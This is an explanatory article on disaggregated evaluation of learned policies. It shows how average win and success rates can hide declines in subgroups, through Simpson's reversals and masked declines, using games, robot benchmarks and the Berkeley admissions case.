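# Disaggregated evaluation of learned policies: how average win rates hide declines and how splitting the results reveals them

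## What a win rate averages over

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for different parts of a test, rather than only as one overall score. Researchers developed it to check whether AI systems work equally well for different groups of people, and it is just as useful for learned policies. A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, for choosing the next action based on what it can observe. Such policies can play board games, steer robot arms, or drive language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Developers usually summarize a test of a policy as the share of attempts that succeeded, called the win rate in games and the success rate in robotics. This figure can hold steady or even rise while the policy gets worse at part of its task.

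### One policy, 1,147 games

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy that learned to play Generals.io, an online strategy game, by playing against itself. Two players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, but they see only their own cells and the cells next to them. From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the researchers ran the policy without changing it on the game's public ladder, where a matchmaker picks the opponents. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%.

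Each of those games is a trial, one complete attempt that ends in success or failure. For a robot, a trial is one run at a task, and for a language-model agent, it is one assignment. If a game allows draws, researchers often count a draw as half a win, as *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) does. The 82.5% is an aggregate, a single number that summarises all the trials.

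Of the games, 1,069 were against human players. Straka and colleagues sort these into four subgroups (sets of trials that share a property) by the opponent's rating at the time. The two columns of shares are calculated from their counts.

| Opponent's rating | Games | Share of games | Win rate | Share × win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and above | 158 | 14.8% | 69.6% | 10.3 |
| 90–99 | 330 | 30.9% | 79.7% | 24.6 |
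| 80–89 | 235 | 22.0% | 84.3% | 18.5 |
| Below 80 | 346 | 32.4% | 88.4% | 28.6 |
| All humans | 1,069 | 100% | 82.0% | 82.0 |

The third column is the mix: the share of all trials that falls in each subgroup. The last column adds up to the aggregate, and it always will, because an aggregate win rate is a weighted sum:

aggregate = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₖpₖ

Here k is the number of subgroups, each s is a subgroup's share of the trials, and each p is the win rate in that subgroup. The shares add up to 1. The win rates depend on how well the policy plays against each kind of opponent, while the shares depend on who was online and whom the matchmaker chose.

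The average win rate therefore depends on both the policy and the mix of opponents. Suppose the matchmaker had arranged 346 games against the top band and 158 against the bottom one, the reverse of what happened, and the policy had won at the same rate within each band. Its win rate against humans would have been 78.7%. It would have been 69.6% against the top band alone and 88.4% against the bottom band alone, with the same policy parameters in every case.

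A single opponent can shift the win rate. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, played 249 of the 1,147 games, more than a fifth, and the policy won 184 of them (73.9%). It won 84.9% of the other 898 games.

The effect grows when the pools of opponents have less in common. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) tested DeepNash, a policy for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs, and 42 of 50 ranked matches (84%) against expert humans. It played 800 games against each of the six programs that could be run automatically and 30 against each of the other two. Pooling all 4,910 games gives a win rate of 98.7%, because the matches against humans are only 1% of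 the total. The paper reports the two results separately.

This applies outside games too. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that classifies faces as male or female and is less accurate on darker skin. Retesting it on only light-skinned faces would sharply raise its measured accuracy, even though its ability to classify faces had not changed.

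### Counting trials or counting tasks

There are two common ways to set the weights. A trial-weighted average counts every trial equally by setting each s to that task's share of the trials, so tasks with more trials count for more. An equal-weight average is the plain mean of the tasks' rates, so every s is 1/k.

The choice between weighting by trial and weighting tasks equally can decide which of two policies looks better. In an invented example, a tester runs a robot policy 80 times at stacking cups and 20 times at opening a drawer. It stacks the cups in 72 runs (90%) and opens the drawer in 8 (40%). Its trial-weighted average is 80% (80 successes in 100 trials), and its equal-weight average, the mean of 90% and 40%, is 65%. A rival policy, tested the same number of times on each task, stacks the cups in 64 runs (80%) and opens the drawer in 14 (70%), for a trial-weighted average of 78%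 and an equal-weight average of 75%. The first policy is two points ahead on the trial-weighted average but ten points behind on the equal-weight average.

Which average to use depends on its purpose. The trial-weighted average predicts overall success if the policy will face tasks in the same proportions as in the test. The 80% figure is therefore the right one for a kitchen that needs four cups stacked for every drawer opened. But there is no reason to expect 80% success in use if the tester ran 80 cup trials just because cups are quick to reset.

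Equal weighting avoids that problem but, as Burnell and colleagues point out, it treats every task as equally important. Their example is BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, where a task about understanding sports affects the overall score as much as a task about causal reasoning. Equal weighting also depends on how the tasks are divided. Listing the top drawer and the bottom drawer as separate tasks raises the weight on drawers to two thirds.

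One paper may use both kinds of average, so readers have to check which one a figure is. In *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that disturbs a task in seven ways, for example by changing the light, the camera or the robot's starting position. With RoboMonkey, a method that samples several actions and picks one to execute, success ranged from 56.5% to 94.1% across the seven disturbances. They report an overall figure of 77.6%, but the plain mean of the seven rates is 79.0%. For all five methods in that comparison, the overall figure is 1.2 to 1.5 points below the plain mean, as one would expect if the harder disturbances had more trials. On four tasks with a different simulated arm, the average they report for RoboMonkey, 65.6%, is the plain mean.

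For the Generals.io policy, weighting the four rating bands equally gives an average win rate of 80.5%, slightly lower than the 82.0% from weighting every game equally.

### How far chance moves a win rate

Even with a fixed mix, a second batch of games would give a slightly different win rate. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a success rate p over n trials it is

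standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives this formula for tests of language models and recommends that evaluators print the result next to every score.

If a policy wins 60% of 100 trials, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. With 20 trials, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.110, or 11 points. As a rule of thumb, the observed rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The true rate therefore plausibly lies between 50% and 70% after 100 trials, and between 38% and 82% after 20. The wider range includes both a policy that loses most of its trials and one that wins four out of five. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

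Splitting the results makes each estimate less precise. The Generals.io policy's overall win rate has a standard error of 1.1 points, and Straka and colleagues report a margin of two standard errors, ±2.2 points. For the 158 games against the top band, which readers would most like to know about, the standard error is 3.7 points, more than three times as large.

Trial counts vary across published work. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* used 100 games per opponent, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) used 2,000 games for each headline win rate (at most 1.1 points) and 400 to 600 for each cell of its broader sweeps (at most 2.5 points). According to the study, 400 to 600 games are enough to rank broad training regimes but too few to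 separate neighbouring ones. The number of trials needed to detect a decline of a given size in a subgroup must be calculated separately, and it is usually larger than people expect.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that the chance of winning stays constant. People easily break these assumptions. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a 20-game match between Ataraxos, another Stratego policy, and Pim Niemeijer, a leading player. The researchers chose a long match partly to give Niemeijer a chance to find and exploit weaknesses, and they told him that the policy would not adapt to him. The paper therefore describes the outcomes as far from independent and identically distributed.

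Trials that come in related clusters cause a similar problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that standard errors that account for clusters can be more than three times as large as naive ones on two popular language-model tests. Mithraaaa's 249 games are also a cluster, so they give less information about how the policy fares against strong players in general than games against 249 different people would.

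### From groups of people to groups of trials

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports performance separately for different groups of people. In their deliberately extreme example, a test set has 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every group A item right and every group B item wrong. Its accuracy is 90% overall and 0% for group B.

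*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) credits earlier researchers with introducing the term "disaggregated evaluation", but the practice is older than the term. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) had already proposed that developers publish results broken down by population group and by combinations of groups. The US Food and Drug Administration requires separate results by race, gender and age in clinical trials. Face recognition researchers have split their results since the early 2000s, both by test conditions (pose and lighting) and by race, gender and age.

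The best-known case is the Gender Shades study of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Burnell and colleagues cite its finding that one of the programs, with an overall accuracy of 90%, had an error rate of 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. People often call such studies audits, but Barocas and colleagues avoid the word because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed responsibilities, and it usually covers procedures and documents as well as outputs.

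The main contribution of Barocas and colleagues is a set of design questions, eleven in their one-page summary, and several apply to policies almost unchanged. One question is whether the evaluation is confirmatory, testing a hypothesis that the evaluators fixed beforehand, or exploratory, in which case it can suggest a problem but not confirm it. They judge that most of the famous examples are exploratory. Another question is whether the test takes place in a laboratory or in the setting where people use the system.

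A difference between groups may be caused by something else that varies with them. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. The institute noted that the cause might be a difference in the time between the photographs. Similarly, a game policy may seem weak against one type of opponent because it met that opponent mostly on large maps, which are harder for it.

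Burnell and colleagues widened the argument from fairness to AI evaluation in general. They ask researchers to break results down by any feature that affects or might affect performance, to build tests that vary those features systematically, and to release the outcome of every test item. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Straka and colleagues do better than most. They released the replays of all 1,147 rated games, so anyone can split the results in ways the researchers never considered.

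Burnell and colleagues also concede that labelling each item takes work and that small slices of data produce patterns that are only noise. Slices shrink quickly when an evaluator splits the results by two or three properties at once. The idea of splitting results has spread to language-model leaderboards, where *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) proposes that users choose which parts of a benchmark matter to them and compare models on those parts.

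For learned policies, the useful groups are groups of trials, and five ways of forming them matter most. Splitting by environment separates trials by the map, scene or task in which the policy acts. Splitting by difficulty orders them by expected difficulty, such as the number of steps a task requires. The rating table above splits them by opponent.

Splitting by seed compares results across several policies. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or a trial, and training with the same recipe under five seeds produces five policies of uneven strength. Straka and colleagues saw this with the setting they chose for their final policy. One of its five training runs ended low, and on its own the setting's advantage was not statistically significant. Splitting by version compares an updated policy with its predecessor on the same trials to find what used to work but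 no longer does.

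## How an average can rise while its parts fall

An overall win rate can hide a decline after an update in two main ways. Gains against some opponents may outweigh losses against others, or the new version may play worse against every opponent but have faced easier ones during its test. People often call both Simpson's paradox, although they have different causes and need different remedies.

The table gives exact definitions of both patterns and of a third, order inversion. In it, p is the old version's win rate in a subgroup and q is the new version's.

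| Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|
| Masked decline | q is below p in at least one subgroup, but gains elsewhere keep the new aggregate at or above the old one |
| Simpson's reversal | q is below p in every subgroup, but the new aggregate is higher because the two versions faced different mixes (or the same with every direction switched) |
| Order inversion | One version does worse on trials that ought to be easier for it than on harder ones |

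An order inversion concerns a single version of the policy and involves no average. Identifying one requires ranking the trials by difficulty using something other than the policy's own results, such as the opponents' ratings before the game. If "easy" only meant "the policy usually wins", no inversion could occur.

### Gains that hide a loss

Suppose a policy plays 20% of its games against easy opponents, 50% against medium ones and 30% against hard ones, both before and after an update. The win rates below are invented.

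| Opponents | Share of games | Old version | New version | Change (points) | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 95% | 80% | −15 | −3.0 |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 66% | +6 | +3.0 |
| Hard | 30% | 30% | 42% | +12 | +3.6 |
| All | 100% | 58.0% | 61.6% | +3.6 | +3.6 |

The last column breaks down the 3.6-point rise. Medium and hard opponents together add 6.6 points, and easy opponents subtract 3.0. The 15-point fall against easy opponents lowers the average so little because they account for only a fifth of the games.

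The smaller a subgroup's share of the games, the further its win rate can fall without lowering the average. In this example, the win rate against easy opponents could drop to 62% before the overall win rate fell below its old value of 58.0%. If a subgroup with 5% of the games went from all wins to all losses, a gain of 5.3 percentage points in the other games would offset it.

With a 62% win rate against easy opponents, the policy would also be doing worse against them than against medium ones, which is an order inversion. The table contains no inversion, because the win rates of 80%, 66% and 42% still decrease as opponents get harder. A tester who checked only that easy opponents were still the easiest to beat would therefore miss the 15-point fall.

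Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, list all 27 possible results of a comparison in which two subgroups and their total can each favour one side, the other or neither. They count only four as Simpson's paradox, those in which both subgroups favour the same side but the total favours the other side or neither. A masked decline is not among them, because one subgroup rises while the other falls. It is also less surprising, since people would expect the average of a rise and a fall to go either way.

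Researchers do not always distinguish Simpson's paradox from a masked decline. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no increase in bias, but splitting them by context revealed significant declines for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in ambiguous contexts. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but a decline in some contexts with none overall seems closer to a masked decline.

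### Easier opponents, higher score

A Simpson's reversal can occur only if the two versions face different mixes of opponents. In this second invented example, the old version plays mostly strong opponents and the new version plays mostly weak ones.

| Opponents | Old version: games | Old version: wins | New version: games | New version: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 280 (35%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
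| Weak | 200 | 170 (85%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

The new version is five points worse against strong opponents and five points worse against weak ones, yet its overall win rate is 25 points higher. To see why, write s for a subgroup's share of the old version's games and t for its share of the new version's games. The change in the aggregate is then the sum of two parts, each added up over the subgroups:

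performance part = sum of s × (q − p) = 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−5) = −5 points

mix part = sum of (t − s) × q = (−0.6) × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = +30 points

Worse play cost the new version 5 points, and easier opponents gave it 30.

If both versions face the same mix, t equals s and the mix part is zero. Only the performance part remains, so if the win rate falls in every group, the average must also fall, and a Simpson's reversal is impossible. On the old version's mix, the new version would win 40% and the old version 45%. On the new version's mix, the new version would win 70% and the old version 75%.

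*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) states the same result for actions in general and calls it a "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the subgroups' shares of the population. Pearl thinks reversals seem impossible at first because people read the table as a claim about causes, and they rightly believe that no drug can harm both men and women while helping people as a whole.

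A small difference in the mix of opponents can cause a reversal. In the example, win rates are 50 percentage points higher against weak opponents than against strong ones, while the two versions differ by only 5 points. The new version would have the higher average if its share of weak opponents were more than 10 percentage points above the old version's. Reversals are especially likely when subgroups differ greatly in difficulty and the versions differ only slightly, as is usual after a routine update.

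An average can hide a decline even when the mix of opponents is fixed. The mix was fixed in the first example, yet the total did not show the loss against easy opponents. When subgroups move in opposite directions, the performance part of the change depends on the mix used to measure it. If the new version in that example had faced 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard opponents, it would have won 68.2% of its games, 10.2 points more than the old version won on the old mix. Performance accounts for a gain of 3.6 points when measured on the old mix and a loss of 3.3 points when measured on the new one. Both figures are correct, because the new version wins more often than the old version on the old mix but less often on the new mix.

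This arithmetic works because a win rate is a plain average over trials, but it does not carry over to every score. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that accuracy is the same whether averaged item by item or computed on the whole test set. That is not true of F1, which combines two kinds of error rate, or of BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference text. For such scores, an evaluator cannot assume that the overall result is an average of the subgroup results.

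### Unequal mixes in practice

The best-known historical case comes from university admissions. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) studied 12,763 graduate applications to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If it had admitted men and women at the same overall rate, it would have admitted 277 more women.

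Departments made the decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four had a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of only 26 women, and six had a statistically significant bias against men.

This happened because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. The researchers calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted women at its overall rate, and added up the results. Berkeley had admitted about 60 more women than this total.

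"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" also uses two invented departments to show that a difference in where men and women apply can by itself produce a gap in admission rates. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and half of its 200 female applicants. "Social warfare" admits a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, yet together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

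The textbook account *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) reports that Berkeley's six largest departments admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women who applied. Applying each sex's admission rates to one fixed mix of departments, the textbook gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Women had the higher rate in four of the six departments and men in the other two, so the most famous example of a Simpson's reversal does not strictly meet the definition. Many retellings also mention a lawsuit over the figures, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found that there never was one.

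Bickel and colleagues pointed out that even the corrected campus-wide figure could show no net bias when some departments were strongly biased against women and others against men. An average win rate can hide a decline in the same way. Their calculation also assumes that the men and women applying to a given department were equally well qualified, which they could not easily check.

In tests of language-model agents, unequal mixes of tasks can come from sensible data cleaning. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a model to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task would succeed, based on the agent's actions and the responses it received. Tasks on which an agent always succeeds or always fails are useless for this purpose, so they dropped such tasks separately for each agent. Of the 214 simulated medical consultations in AgentClinic, 150 remained for GPT-5-mini,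 117 for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and 112 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Of 200 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench, 123 remained for GPT-5-mini, 111 for Qwen3 and 94 for DeepSeek.

Gill and colleagues did not use the remaining tasks to rank the agents, but someone reusing the data might, and the ranking could be misleading. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agent X always solves 60, never solves 10, and solves the other 30 in 40% of its attempts. Agent Y always solves 10, never solves 60, and solves the other 30 in 50% of its attempts. Over all the tasks, X succeeds 72% of the time and Y 25%. If the tasks that each agent always or never solves are removed from its results, X scores 40% and Y scores 50%, because the filter removes mostly successes from X's results and mostly failures from Y's. A fair comparison would use the same tasks for both agents.

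### When the average is enough

A developer who has to release one version might reply that the average, measured on a fixed mix, is all that matters. The argument has three premises:

1. The test has the same mix of trials as real use.
2. The mix in real use will not change.
3. A gain in one subgroup makes up for an equal loss in another, counted in trials.

If all three are true, the version with the higher aggregate will succeed more often in use, and nothing else matters. This argument has merit, because rejecting every update that made any subgroup worse would block most updates, including many that help nearly everyone.

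The easiest premise to check is that the mix of cases in the test matches the mix in actual use. The two mixes nearly match for the Generals.io policy's ladder games, but probably not for a benchmark whose designers chose trial counts for convenience. In the first example, the new version's lead disappears once easy opponents make up about 35% of games instead of 20%, if the ratio of medium to hard opponents stays the same. A developer who knows the real mix can reweight the subgroup win rates to match it, but only if someone has reported those rates.

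Even a mix that matches today may stop matching, because players who find a strategy that beats a policy tend to use it more often, and other players copy them. If opponents could choose the mix entirely, the policy's win rate would fall to that of its worst subgroup. An update with a masked decline can still improve this worst case. In the first example, the worst subgroup's win rate rises from 30% to 42%, so the new version is the safer choice against opponents who target weaknesses.

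Whether gains in one part make up for losses in another is a value judgement that more trials cannot settle. One win may be as good as another on a game ladder, but a household robot's opening more drawers hardly makes up for its dropping more glasses. In the first example, the gains of 6.6 points are 2.2 times the 3.0-point decline, so the update does more harm than good if losing to an easy opponent matters more than 2.2 times as much as losing to any other. The people who benefit may also differ from those who lose out. A customer whose simple requests have stopped working gains nothing when someone else's difficult requests succeed.

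Subgroup results are useful even when all three premises hold. If the developer can identify the type of opponent before a game, the old version can play the easy opponents and the new version can play the rest. In the first example, that combination would win 64.6% of games, three percentage points more than the new version alone.

### Which table to trust

Splitting the results does not always give the right answer. If the table's rows for strong and weak opponents were relabeled "long games" and "short games", and both versions had played the same 1,000 opponents, the new version would still be worse in both rows. It would win 30% of long games instead of 35% and 80% of short games instead of 85%. It would also still win 70% of games overall, compared with 45% for the old version.

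This time the overall figure is the one to trust. The new version attacks earlier, so it quickly wins many games that the old version would have dragged out, and those games move from the "long" row to the "short" row. The games that still run long are the hardest ones, and the short games now include many that used to be closer contests, so the policy's improvement makes both rows look worse.

A tester can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone. Pearl credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that, for identical data, the split table can be the right one to use in one setting and the combined table in another. Pearl argues that the choice depends on what causes what. Opponent strength affects the result, and in the original example it also differed between the versions for reasons unrelated to how well they played. This distorts the overall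 comparison, so the tester should split by opponent strength. Game length is partly an effect of how the policy plays, so splitting by it hides part of the improvement that the tester wants to measure.

Pearl's conditions for splitting by a single variable are that the action must not affect the variable, and that the split must block every route by which the action and the outcome could be associated without one causing the other. For policies, this usually means splitting by things that are fixed before the trial starts and do not depend on the version, such as the map, the starting position or the wording of the task. Game length, the number of movements a robot makes and the number of tools an agent calls fail the first condition because the policy affects them. The filter in *Divergent Paths* also fails it, because whether a task has mixed outcomes depends on the agent's results.

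Splitting results by a variable can mislead even when the policy does not affect that variable. Suppose a laboratory runs the new version at one site and the old version at another, and both sites have the same mix of opponents. Staff flag a game for review if it was played at the new version's site or if the opponent was strong. Among the flagged games, the old version faced only strong opponents, while the new version faced all kinds, so the new version would look better even if the two were equally good.

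Sometimes both tables are right, but for different questions. A game ladder matches a policy with stronger opponents as its rating rises, so a better version may win no more often than its predecessor. The overall win rate correctly describes how often the new version wins on the ladder, but the split by opponent's rating is a better guide to how well it plays against a given opponent. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) explains that the right table generally depends on both the causal effect of interest and the role of the splitting variable. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay likewise object to looking for a single correct table, since the same data in the same setting can be used to answer more than one question.

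Pearl adds that both tables may be wrong. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay reply that they know of no such case among the published examples of the paradox and suggest that it may be only a mathematical possibility. But such a case could easily arise in tests of policies. If two versions faced different opponents and also played on different maps, splitting the results by opponent alone would still compare the versions on different maps.

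Adding more variables may not help, because each further split can reverse the answer again. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and parental income. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) discusses how this can be abused by choosing a split because it reverses an unwelcome result. The best protection is to design the test so that both versions face the same opponents, maps and starting positions. Then the overall comparison is fair for that mix, and so are comparisons split by opponent, map or starting position.

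### Gaps between subgroups

Comparing one subgroup with another is harder than comparing two versions on the same subgroup. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person has public health insurance. They show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally across groups when the groups' data differ. A gap may just mean that the outcome is harder to predict for one group. For the same reason, the Generals.io policy's lower win rate against top-rated players is not a sign of a fault.

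One remedy is to compare each subgroup with a reweighted version of the whole population. In an invented example, a policy wins 65% of its games overall but 50% on large maps. Across all maps, half of its opponents are strong, and it wins 50% of games against strong opponents and 80% against weak ones. On large maps, 80% of its opponents are strong. With that mix, its overall win rates against strong and weak opponents would give 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56%. The mix of opponents therefore accounts for 9 points of the 15-point gap. Something else, perhaps the large maps themselves, must explain the other 6.

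Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. Differences in the groups' other recorded characteristics explained much of the gap in performance when the task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. These differences generally did not explain the gap when the task was to predict public health insurance coverage.

The method's limits also apply to policies. A badly fitted model can pass the same check, so explaining a gap does not show that the model is good. Selection bias is harder to deal with. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if the process that decides which cases enter the data favours some outcomes or groups, both the plain subgroup comparison and the statistical alternatives may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about that process. A game server that deletes the record of a game when a player disconnects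 would cause this problem if losing players disconnect more often, especially if some kinds of player do so more than others.

These warnings apply most directly to order inversions, which are by definition gaps between subgroups. A masked decline is easier to interpret because the old and new versions are tested on the same subgroup. If the trials within it are also the same, the subgroup's difficulty cannot explain why the new version does worse.

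## Splitting results by environment and task

The environment is a good first way to split results, because the tester sets it before the trial begins. Environments can differ in their rules, layout, sensors, starting state and task. In a game, the rules might let players see more of the map, or the map might be bigger. In a robot trial, the camera might be on the wrist instead of the ceiling, the cup might start on its side, or the task might be to open a drawer instead of stacking cups.

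A policy can improve in one environment and get worse in another because it uses the same parameters in both. Training adjusts those parameters to raise the score on the training data, which can damage behaviour the policy rarely needs in that data. The policy can also learn a habit that helps in one environment but hurts in another. For example, a robot trained in a kitchen where the cup is always on the left may learn to reach left. It will then do better in that kitchen but worse in kitchens where the cup is on the right.

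Small changes to an environment can lower a policy's success rate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of nearly identical simulated scenes between which a robot policy's success rate dropped. The scenes in a pair differed only in position, orientation or size, such as how far a basket stood from its usual place. They then tested whether seven world models (learned simulators that predict what the robot's camera will see next) reproduced the drops. On RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change. A tester who replaces the real environment with a world model to save time may therefore miss the declines that a split by environment should reveal.

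### Starting after a mistake

Robot tests usually begin from a tidy scene. On LIBERO, a popular set of 130 simulated tasks, the best policies now succeed almost every time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the starting state in *LIBERO-Recover*. They ran six policies on the tasks and, when a policy failed on its own, saved the scene after the mistake if the task was still possible. This produced 2,178 new starting points.

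The table shows success rates for two policies from a normal start and from these saved failures.

| Task group | GR00T N1.5, normal start | GR00T N1.5, after a failure | OpenVLA-OFT, normal start | OpenVLA-OFT, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 92.0% | 5.7% | 97.6% | 15.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 92.0% | 26.0% | 98.4% | 32.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86.0% | 26.3% | 97.9% | 24.6% |
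| LIBERO-100 | 76.0% | 13.3% | 94.5% | 19.3% |

Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four levels. At the first, the robot only has to try again, for example after a missed grasp. At the second, the object has moved a little and the robot must adjust. At the third, the robot must first fix the object's position, for example by setting upright a bowl it knocked over. At the fourth, something else in the scene blocks the task and the robot has to clear it. On LIBERO-Object, a policy called π0 recovered from 56.4%, 41.9%, 24.6% and 8.4% of failures at the four levels, respectively. On LIBERO-100, none of the six tested policies recovered from any fourth-level failure.

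The ranking of policies changed too. Wan2-Policy beat GR00T N1.5 by 14.4 percentage points on LIBERO-100 from a normal start, but trailed it by 5 points after a failure.

The normal success rates can still be right despite these numbers. The saved scenes are hard because they come from runs that went badly, and the normal rate already counts runs in which the policy slipped and recovered. How much the weakness matters depends on how often a robot encounters such scenes. If a fifth of OpenVLA-OFT's attempts at LIBERO-Object began from one, its success rate would be 0.8 × 98.4 + 0.2 × 32.6 = 85.2%. A share of one fifth could be realistic for a home where people keep moving things.

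The researchers also tried to fix the problem by adding to the training data 3,184 recordings of human operators steering the robot out of failures. OpenVLA-OFT's mean success rate after a failure rose from 23.0% to 25.4%, but its success rate from a normal start on LIBERO-100 fell from 94.5% to 91.6%. GR00T N1.5's mean success rate from a normal start rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, while its rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. The mean alone would hide that drop, though with ten runs per task, a change of 1.5 points could easily be chance.

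### One average for four kinds of task

Splitting results by task can show that hardly any task has a result close to the average. In *DexHoldem*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a human-like robot hand move cards and chips on a poker table. They tested nine policies in 80 physical trials each, divided equally among picking up cards, pushing chips, pulling chips, and putting down or showing cards. A trial was a full success only if the robot completed the action without disturbing the rest of the table.

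The two leading policies, π0 and π0.5, each fully succeeded in 38 of 80 trials (47.5%). Both succeeded on all 20 pickups, but on only 5 of 20 chip pushes and 3 of 20 chip pulls. They succeeded on half of the card put-downs and reveals. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of each rate, but luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 successes and 20.

A poker-playing robot's success rate with chips matters because one failed action can spoil a whole hand. Suppose a hand needs one pickup, one put-down and one chip push, the steps are independent, and the robot can't retry. At the measured rates, it would complete all three steps 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time, far less often than the average of 47.5% might suggest. When Chen and colleagues paired π0 with a language model that read the table and chose the actions, the robot finished 4 of 33 hands (12.1%). The close match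 is a coincidence, since real hands varied in length, the robot could retry, people sometimes helped and the language model made mistakes.

Split results are also harder to interpret when one task depends on another. If a policy failed to pick up a card, Chen and colleagues counted the paired put-down as a failure too. A weak policy's put-down rate therefore partly measures how well it picks up cards. This doesn't affect the two best policies, which never failed a pickup.

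The same benchmark tests how well language models read the state of the game from a photograph. Across eight kinds of information, GPT 5.5 averaged 66.8% and GPT 6 Astra averaged 80.2%. But on reading the community cards (the shared cards in the middle of the table), GPT 5.5 scored 61.5% and GPT 6 Astra only 20.5%. A developer who switched to the newer model because of its higher average would have cut accuracy on those cards by two thirds. The evidence is thin, because the card-reading scores are consistent with a test of 13 problems, each attempted three times.

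### How the scoring scale sets the weights

Success rates all run from 0% to 100%, but scores in many games have no such limit. Excellent play may earn 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another, so researchers often divide a policy's score in each game by a human player's score before averaging. This makes the scores look comparable, but it also determines how much each game affects the average.

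A hypothetical policy plays ten games. Before an update, it matches the human score (1.0) in nine games and reaches five times the human score (5.0) in the tenth. After the update, its score falls to 0.9 in each of the nine and rises to 10 in the tenth.

old mean = (9 × 1.0 + 5)/10 = 1.40

new mean = (9 × 0.9 + 10)/10 = 1.81

The mean rises by 29% although the policy got worse at nine of the ten games. Each game has a weight of one tenth, but the nine declines together subtract only 0.09 from the mean, while the one gain adds 0.50. The tenth game dominates because its scores can vary much more than the others'. A game in which the human player did badly also has a large influence, because dividing by a small number enlarges every difference in score.

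Other summaries of the same scores lead to the opposite conclusion. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and so does a trimmed mean that excludes the highest- and lowest-scoring games. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, falls from 1.175 to 1.145.

Another common remedy is to rescale every game so that the worst policy in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The result then depends on which other policies are included. If the only other entry is a policy that scores zero everywhere, the old version averages 0.95 and the new one 0.91. Adding a specialist that scores 100 in the tenth game and zero elsewhere raises the top of that game's scale to 100. The averages fall to 0.905 and 0.82, and the old version's lead more than doubles, although neither version's raw scores have changed.

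Even a plain success rate depends on what counts as success. If DexHoldem had given full credit for actions that disturbed the table, π0.5 would have led π0 by 61.2% to 57.5% instead of tying.

### Redundant tasks and Nash averaging

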